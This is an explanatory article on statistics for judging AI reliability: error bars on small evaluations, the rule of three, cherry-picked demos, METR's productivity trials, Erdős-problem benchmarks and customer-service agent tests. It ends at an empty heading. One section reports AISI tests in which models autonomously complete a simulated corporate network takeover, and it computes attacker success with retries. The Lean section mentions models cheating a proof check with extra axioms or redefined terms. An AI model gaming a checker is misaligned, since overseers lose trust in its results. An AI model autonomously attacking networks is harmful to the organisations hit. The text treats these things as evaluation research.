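# Judging the reliability of AI systems from occasional successes: base rates, rare failures and the limits of anecdote

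## What one success shows, and what a failure rate needs

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated number of uses or length of time. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long set numerical targets for it. It is harder to judge in AI systems because the large language models behind them (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and now write code, operate software and answer customers) often give different results on identical attempts. A model that repairs a program once may fail at the same repair later. Most people learn about these systems from single episodes, such as a solved problem or an absurd mistake, but a single episode does not establish how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

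NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework that is now under revision, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard: the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A failure rate therefore applies only to the conditions it was measured under. NIST wants test sets to represent the mix of inputs and circumstances that a system meets in real use. A coding assistant that passes 95% of short, self-contained exercises fails 5% of them, but its failure rate inside a million-line codebase has to be measured separately.

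A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, hours or miles, and it can't be interpreted without knowing which. This denominator is usually the part left out. Even a low rate can produce many failures in wide use. A service that fails on 0.1% of requests and handles a million requests a day will fail a thousand times a day. Tail failures are rare enough that ordinary testing will probably miss them, but wide use will expose them.

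Capability is a much weaker notion than reliability. A system has a capability if it does the task in at least some attempts. A model that proves a hard theorem once in fifty tries has the capability but is very unreliable at it. A pocket calculator is extremely reliable within a tiny range of capabilities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, as a composite score of how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. (An agent is a model that takes actions as well as producing text.) One component takes an agent's success rate $p$ on each task and scores it as $(2p-1)^2$, so an agent that fails every time gets the maximum consistency score. Consistency is a sensible thing to measure, but nobody can convert this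 score into a probability of failure. The paper tested 15 models, five times per task, on two benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and the main finding was that the composite score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases in which accuracy rose substantially.

### The case for anecdotes

An anecdote is good evidence for a capability. One verified instance of an AI model doing X refutes the claim that no model can do X, even if a thousand other attempts failed.

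For some purposes, one success is enough. A hazard evaluation tests whether a system could do something dangerous, and a person who would misuse the system does not care much about its average performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack against a corporate network, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole sequence in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access. The words "at least" are right, and one success in ten would also have justified them.

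Retrying can make a system that fails on most attempts useful to an attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, and attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so an attacker with ten tries gets in about 97% of the time. (Researchers call the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed pass^k.) This calculation assumes the attacker can keep trying after a failure. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, but on a real network a failed attempt may well get the attacker noticed.

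Even this modest use of a success requires that the success be real and hard to achieve by luck. A success doesn't count if a human operator gave hints, the answer was in the training data, or a scoring flaw let a failed attempt pass. Completing a 32-step attack by luck is hard, whereas a correct answer to a yes-or-no question could easily be a guess.

Although one success establishes that a model has a capability, a handful of failures does not establish that it lacks one. A model that fails ten attempts out of ten could still have a success rate of 26%, as calculated below, which would be very useful to an attacker. Failure within a fixed computing budget is even weaker evidence that a capability is absent, because AISI found that performance on its simulation was still improving at the largest budget it allowed.

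### Three out of ten, six out of ten

Estimating a success rate takes more evidence than showing that success is possible. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The success count had doubled in a month, but that alone doesn't show that the underlying success rate had doubled.

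A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with an observed count. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, excludes rates that would make a count that high or that low too unlikely. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 7% to 65%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%.

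| Checkpoint | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

A true rate of 45% is well inside both intervals. But two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the rates is clear, so a direct comparison is better. If the two checkpoints had identical success rates, nine successes in twenty attempts would split between them at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time, so this result does not establish an improvement.

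The two counts still make it likely that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate. If every success rate is assumed to be equally plausible beforehand, the probability is about 90%. Telling a true 30% from a true 60% by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) would take around 40 attempts with each checkpoint. AISI also based its claim of stronger results on a second simulation, which no model had finished before and which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the original simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same count as the April checkpoint, but that doesn't show that the two models are equally good at it.

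AISI's ten attempts are not unusually few. Tests of advanced skills are expensive to build and run, so they tend to be small, and the usual formula for error bars behaves badly on small tests. It takes the observed success rate $\hat\theta$ over $N$ trials and computes a standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}}$$

and then goes about two standard errors either side. If the system passes every trial, $\hat\theta$ is 1, the standard error is zero, and the error bar vanishes. Three passes out of three would come with perfect certainty attached. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often the formula goes wrong by simulating tests in which they knew the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result about averages of large samples that justifies the formula.) They drew 100 true rates, generated 200 datasets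 at each of four sizes from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the smaller tests did worse.

As replacements, they prefer Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one. They regard the exact method as overcautious because its intervals are wider than necessary. The choice of method makes little difference for the AISI counts. Wilson's method gives roughly 11% to 60% for 3 in 10 and 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, and these intervals still overlap a great deal.

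### Ten successes in a row

An unbroken run of successes feels far more convincing than three successes in ten attempts, and for some questions it is. Bayes' rule measures the strength of such evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations under one hypothesis about the system divided by their probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the updated odds.

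Suppose the system succeeds either 99% or 50% of the time, and it has just succeeded ten times in a row. The probability of that is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ for a 99% system and $0.5^{10} \approx 0.00098$ for a 50% system. The ten successes therefore favour the 99% hypothesis by about 926 to 1, which is enough to convince almost anyone to reject the 50% hypothesis.

Ten straight successes are strong evidence against a 50% success rate, but they barely help distinguish 99.9% from 99%. A 99.9% system produces ten straight successes with probability $0.999^{10} \approx 0.990$, and a 99% system does so with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, so the result multiplies the odds in favor of 99.9% by only about 1.1. The difference between the two systems is large in practice, since the 99% system fails ten times as often.

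Systems with 99% and 99.9% success rates both nearly always succeed, so a success is little evidence for one rate over the other. A failure is much stronger evidence, since it is ten times as probable under the 99% hypothesis (0.01 against 0.001), and it takes about 254 successes to offset one. A user's growing confidence over a week of good results can therefore be justified, because the results rule out a bad system, and still be no help in deciding whether to leave the system unsupervised, because they barely distinguish a good system from a very good one.

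The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds that held before the evidence. Those odds depend on the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the whole relevant group before anything is known about the particular case. Suppose one system in a thousand succeeds 99% of the time on a difficult task and the other 999 succeed 50% of the time. The odds that a randomly chosen system is the good one are 1 to 999. Ten straight successes multiply those odds by 926, which makes them slightly worse than even. People who ignore the base rate will think they have found the good system about twice as often as they really have.

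### How many clean trials?

The comparison of 99% with 99.9% assumed that those were the only two possibilities. More often, a buyer or regulator wants to know how high a system's failure rate could still be after $n$ runs without a failure.

Let $p$ be the failure rate. Each trial goes well with probability $1-p$, and if trials are independent, all $n$ go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. As $p$ rises, a clean run becomes harder to believe. The conventional cut-off is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

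$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so $np \approx 3$, and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. Each tenfold improvement in reliability requires ten times as many trials to demonstrate, which is the main reason engineers have trouble establishing ultra-low failure rates for flight software.

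| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Odds for a 99.9% system over a 99% system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8,500 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 billion to 1 |

The first row uses the exact equation because the approximation is too high for small $n$ and would give 30%. The same equation, with successes and failures swapped, gives the earlier figure of 26% for the model with no successes in ten attempts.

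It is easy to read too much into the bound. A clean run of 300 does not show that the failure rate *is* 1%. The rate might be 0.5%, or one in a billion, and the run fits those just as well or better. Nor does "95%" mean, strictly, that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound. It describes how often the procedure works over many uses. (Anyone who wants the direct statement can have it by assuming that all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand, in which case the Bayesian answer is nearly the same number. Whether that is a reasonable thing to assume is another question.)

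The test can also reject a good system. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% meets a 1% requirement, yet it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. After one failure the rule of three no longer applies, and it takes about 473 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1%. A team can reasonably respond to a failure by fixing the system and restarting the count, provided that it restarts from zero, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the system.

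The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were really 30 tasks, each repeated ten times, and the system either always managed a given task or never did, the repeats would add almost no information. The effective number of trials would be nearer 30, and the bound would rise from 1% to almost 10%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests whose questions came in related groups like these. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave intervals with the right coverage across all sizes of test. The trials must also resemble the operating conditions, because even 3,000 easy trials bound the failure rate only on easy inputs.

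### Successes that someone chose to report

The arithmetic so far assumes that somebody counted every attempt, but most successes are published without that count. Even an honest developer may record several demonstrations and post only the good one, and an honest user may share an astonishing answer and forget the six dull ones before it.

If a system succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. Someone who runs the system 20 times can therefore usually get an impressive video of it succeeding, even though it fails on 90% of attempts.

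How strongly that video favors a 90% system over a 10% system depends on the number of attempts behind it. If it shows the only attempt, a success is nine times as probable from the 90% system, so the viewer should multiply the odds in that system's favor by 9. If it shows the best of twenty attempts, the 90% system was practically certain to produce it and the 10% system had an 88% chance, so the viewer should multiply the odds by only about 1.14. The video could look the same in both cases, so a viewer who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell which factor to use. The safe assumption is much closer to the smaller one.

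Selection also affects benchmark scores. Benchmark reports often give a single best result without its uncertainty, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes, even though agents' performance varies both from task to task and between attempts at the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) measured the variation between attempts for coding agents. They ran each of six configurations ten times through a set of 500 programming tasks, according to the summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). A configuration's overall score typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across identical runs.

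That much noise matters, given the size of the improvements people announce. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with this noise, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. A gain of 10 points needs far fewer, perhaps only one. A team that runs its agent ten times and publishes the best score can expect that score to beat the agent's average by about 2.3 points from selection alone.

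### Impressions, and a test of them

A programmer who has used an AI assistant daily for months has seen hundreds of its attempts, including the bad ones, with nobody selecting which ones to show. One might expect this programmer's overall impression of the tool's reliability to be roughly right, even without a tally.

There is one good experiment on how much an informed person's impression of AI is worth, and its result is not encouraging. It measured speed, so it gives no failure rate for any AI system. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in question. Each programmer listed real tasks, about two hours long on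 average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI tools were allowed for that task. The programmers finished 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of the day.

Beforehand, the participants expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks where AI was allowed actually took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

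The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they knew roughly which tasks would take longer. But they thought the tool sped them up when it actually slowed them down, and doing the work did almost nothing to correct them. A plausible explanation is that they remembered the moments when the assistant produced a page of working code better than the minutes they spent checking and repairing its output, though the trial did not test this directly. Becker and colleagues did list the AI's low reliability among the likely causes of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

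Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from the 19% figure, which comes from 16 people working on mature codebases they knew intimately, with the tools of early 2025. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, also described holding back work that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This selection could make the measured effect on programming as a whole look worse than it was. It affects the comparison between the programmers' estimates and the measured effect much less, since they were estimating the effect on the same tasks that METR had timed.

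A second trial, which began in August 2025, had a much larger selection problem. METR (2026) reported in February on 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For programmers who had returned from the first trial, AI now appeared to cut task time by 18%, with an interval running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For newcomers the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but considers its data very weak evidence for how large. Many programmers would no longer agree to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they were withholding some tasks for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from 150 dollars an hour to 50, which probably made the selection worse. In addition, people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had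 taken.

So the data left out the tasks and people most likely to show a large benefit. This selection probably hid successes, whereas the selection behind a demonstration video hides failures. Collecting more of the same data fixes neither problem.

METR has continued to collect self-reports, which are still easy to gather. In its survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Estimates of the change in the *value* of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR cautioned that respondents may be overestimating, citing the gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement in its first trial. Its own staff, who knew about that gap, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had put the gain in value at tenfold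 or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public output from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

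## Open mathematics problems: successes and the number of attempts

A proof is either correct or it isn't, so a solved mathematics problem is firmer evidence than a programmer's impression of having worked faster. AI companies have announced many solutions, mostly without saying how many other problems their models failed on. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to count both successes and failures. Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave five models the same 68 open problems, all posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

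Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, picked the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 listed there as unsolved in August 2026. Many of the rest are obscure questions that might be solvable with modest effort, and a model could reach an impressive total by solving only those. Each model got one attempt per problem, with no human help and at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

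A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 at least once, at a computing cost of more than $220,000.

### Counting the same 68 problems four ways

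Epoch's score of 2 for Astra leaves out a third problem that Astra solved in the same run, because solving it cost $405 and Epoch allowed only $300. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actual prices turned out to be about twice as high, and the attempts that hit the spending limit had cost between $545 and $572.

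| What counts as solved | Solved, out of 68 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, $300 limit | 2 | about $20,000 |
| Same run, with the accidental larger budget | 3 | about $37,000 |
| Any of Epoch's attempts with Astra | 5 | over $220,000 |
| Any solution by anyone, to 29 October 2026 | 17 | unknown |

The $20,000 is what the run would have cost if every attempt had stopped at $300, and the $37,000 is an estimate based on actual spending. The last row comes from the list of solved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a different, unreleased OpenAI model.

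The cost per solved problem rises from about $10,000 in the first row to about $44,000 in the third. Some of the extra money went to solving the same problems again, and much of it to problems that Astra never solved.

Astra solved one problem in 6 of 6 attempts, another in 4 of 4, and three more in 2 of 4, 1 of 3 and 1 of 3. That makes 14 successes in 20 attempts on these five problems, against none in 172 attempts on 56 others. The 3% score describes the list as a whole but is a poor guide to any one problem, because Astra can solve a couple of them nearly every time and most of them rarely or never.

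The repeated attempts also make the comparison between models more informative. Astra solved both of its benchmark problems in all ten attempts at them, while every other model failed on both. A model as good as Astra at those two problems would almost certainly have solved at least one. Without the repeats, two successes against none could easily be luck, since two equally good models that shared two successes would split them this unevenly about half the time.

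Astra's own failures are weaker evidence, because Epoch tried most of the unsolved problems about three times, and three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. More attempts would probably have produced more solutions.

The number of successes can be as hard to establish as the number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. That is 2.5%, close to Astra's score, but nobody had selected those statements for difficulty. Some were also parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of these as unambiguously resolved.

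### Announced successes

One of the best-known claims about AI and Erdős problems concerned finding published solutions, not producing new ones. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. His website listed a problem as open when he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

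Finding ten forgotten papers was a success at searching the literature, but it is no evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new. Epoch's benchmark also relies on Bloom's knowledge of which problems are open. The risk of an overlooked solution is smaller there, because mathematicians have studied most of the 68 problems heavily for decades.

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said AI models were very good at going through long lists of problems to find easy ones. He also described the results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Later that year he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that most of this evidence had not been gathered under controlled conditions. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary of the lecture, he also complained that companies often left out the cost and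 the amount of human guidance, and that it was often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

Leaving out failed attempts understates the cost of each success. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, put the cost of each result at under $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them. If nine attempts failed for every one that succeeded, the true cost per result would be up to $20,000.

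In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI reported that its agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) while solving it, and about 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. An estimate based only on the solved problem would therefore leave out more than half of the computing.

### The 722 manuscripts

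On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which can't be compared with Astra's benchmark score, about a third as high, because the 4,000 counts problems, and each may have taken one attempt or fifty. OpenAI also chose which results to publish and did not release data on the problems its model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports. So nobody outside the company can tell how hard the list was. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions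 itself, which would have let it choose ones it could answer. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that they suspect this because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed.

OpenAI estimated that an average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, but that average covers only successes. If each failure used as much computing as a success, the figure including failures would be about 32 hours per result. In Epoch's benchmark run, failures used more than successes because every failed attempt ran until it had used its entire budget.

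It is also unclear how many of the results are correct. At release, 127 of the 372 had Lean proofs. By late November, about 42% of the main results had one, by the repository's own count. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the errors, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the one behind the withdrawals.

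Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has checked all 722. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked through 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs Lean has not checked. He has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

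Checking the rest will be slow. One mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away, according to his colleague in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

### When a low success rate is good enough

A model that fails 97% of the time would be useless for most jobs. It can still be valuable in mathematics, because a failed proof does no harm if someone recognizes it as a failure. What matters then is the cost of attempting and checking until something passes. If a checker accepts a tenth of the outputs, getting one accepted result takes ten attempts on average, and each of them has to be paid for and checked. In general,

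$$\text{expected cost per accepted result}=\frac{\text{attempt cost}+\text{checking cost}}{\text{acceptance rate}}$$

In Epoch's benchmark run, an attempt cost about $300, checking the proofs in Lean cost almost nothing, and the acceptance rate was 2 in 68, so the expected cost was about $10,000 per solved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom reasonably suggest that this may be a modest price for an important open problem.

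Suppose that Lean did not exist and an expert had to spend $2,000 worth of time checking each output. The model would be just as good at mathematics, but the cost per accepted result would rise to about $78,000, mostly for reading wrong proofs. Human checking takes a lot of labor. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses unpublished research problems, thirty experts refereed 39 AI submissions, with two or three referees for each.

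Lean makes proofs easier to check partly by requiring more work from the model. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean version, so Astra's 3% may understate its mathematical ability.

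### An imperfect checker

The formula gives the cost of an *accepted* result, which is the same as the cost of a correct one only if the checker never accepts a wrong proof. Suppose that 2% of a model's outputs are correct, and that the checker accepts every correct one but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 are correct and the checker accepts them all. Of the 980 wrong ones, it accepts 49. That makes 69 accepted outputs, of which 20 are correct:

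$$\frac{20}{20+49}\approx 29\%$$

A checker that catches 95% of wrong proofs sounds reliable, but about 71% of what it accepts here is wrong. There are 49 wrong outputs for every correct one, so even a small rate of mistakes lets through more wrong proofs than there are right ones. The same checker would do well with a better model:

| Outputs that are correct | Checker accepts 5% of wrong ones | 1% | 0.1% |
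|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

*Share of accepted outputs that are correct, if the checker accepts every correct one.*

The first round of First Proof, in early 2026, suggests a realistic base rate, although for older models. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two held up under expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on the same problems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct, after dropping one it had been confident about.

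A bad checker can also make a model look cheaper than it is. If each attempt in the 2% example costs $300 and checking is free, the average cost per accepted result with a perfect checker is $15,000. The 5% checker accepts more than three times as many outputs, so the cost per accepted result falls to about $4,300. The cost per correct result is still $15,000, and someone has to find the correct results among the accepted ones.

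A second checker with the same error rate would raise the share of correct results from 29% to 89% if the two made mistakes independently. But two copies of one AI model would probably accept many of the same bad arguments, and human checkers miss rare errors too.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean checks every step of a proof, so no one has to trust the model that wrote it. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, barring a bug in the software. To prevent cheating, Epoch also uses a program called Comparator, which checks that a submission proves exactly the statement Epoch supplied. A model can't pass by assuming the result as an extra axiom or by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

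The guarantee covers only the Lean proof, and a paper published alongside it may contain a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the simple exercise of proving that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. They wrote a wrong proof that factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 at $x=0$ instead of 1, and asked GPT-6 Astra to turn it into Lean. Astra used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid Lean proof even though the written proof was wrong.

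Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result requires five, so it is weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

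A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended problem is more serious, because even a correct proof may then settle the wrong question. One of the Erdős problems in the experiment by Tsoukalas and colleagues concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, and "density" has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

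Faulty statements can make up a large share of the accepted results even if they are rare on the list, because an incorrectly stated version of a hard problem is often easy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formal statements contain such a mistake, and a model solves 18 of them but only 2% of the other 980, or about 20. Lean would correctly accept all 38 proofs, but nearly half would not solve the intended problem.

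Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that Epoch had formalized with AI. The other 50 came from an existing public library. Reading a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. When time is short, an expert can start with the few statements that a model has solved.

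## Customer-service agents: repeating the same task

A wrong proof does little damage if Lean rejects it, but a customer-service agent can refund the wrong order before anyone checks its work. The company may have to pay for the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages. A company therefore needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

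*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that do this kind of work, with one set of tasks for an online shop and another for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one airline task, the customer wants a one-way economy ticket from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving after 11 a.m., with three checked bags and no travel insurance. The agent has to learn these details through conversation. It has a written policy on matters such as refunds and change fees, and tools to search flights, read customer records and change bookings.

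When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the state it should be in. An agent fails if it books a 10 a.m. flight or adds insurance, even if it was polite.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

To estimate pass@k (at least one success in $k$ attempts) and pass^k (success in all $k$), testers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and work out what they would have seen if they had picked $k$ of those runs at random:

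$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. The estimate of pass^k is the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@k is one minus the share that contain only failures. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 60%. No pair contains two failures, so its estimated pass@2 is 100%. A benchmark's overall score is the average over all its tasks.

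Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ would be simpler, but it overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, its true pass^8 is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. Testers who ran the task ten times and used the simpler method would get 29% on average. The formula above is unbiased, meaning that its average estimate equals the true value.

On any single task, though, the unbiased estimate can be far off when $k$ is close to $n$. With $k = 8$ and $n = 10$, it is 2% for eight successes, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. *AgentWorld* (2026) interprets the result for eight successes as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the chance would be about 17%. The estimate is reliable only when averaged over many tasks.

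A pass@k well above the average success rate means that an agent can find solutions it doesn't find consistently. That may be a reason to train it further, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the agent will achieve after training.

### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time in different ways. An "even" agent has a 60% chance of success on every task. A "split" agent always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

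| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Split | 60% | 60% | 60% |

These two agents are the extremes, so any agent with a 60% average has a pass^5 between 8% and 60% and a pass@5 between 60% and 99%. Running each task once can't distinguish the two agents, but running each task twice would begin to, because the even agent would succeed both times on about 36% of tasks and the split agent on 60%.

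Which agent is better depends on the job. If there is a free and trustworthy checker and failed attempts do no harm, as with Lean proofs, the even agent is better because it will eventually solve nearly everything. For customer service, a company would usually prefer the split agent, because staff can learn which requests it can't handle and take those themselves.

But until they do, the split agent serves customers no better than the even one. If five customers call, each with a request drawn at random from the whole list, the chance that all five get what they need is $0.6^5$, or 8%, with either agent. Pass^5 gives the chance of serving five customers in a row only if all five have the same request.

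*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls the average success rate "capability" and uses "reliability" to mean the share of tasks that an agent solves on every run. By that definition, the split agent is far more reliable. But both agents fail on 40% of requests, and a customer who calls once will care only about that failure rate.

### Results in 2024 and 2026

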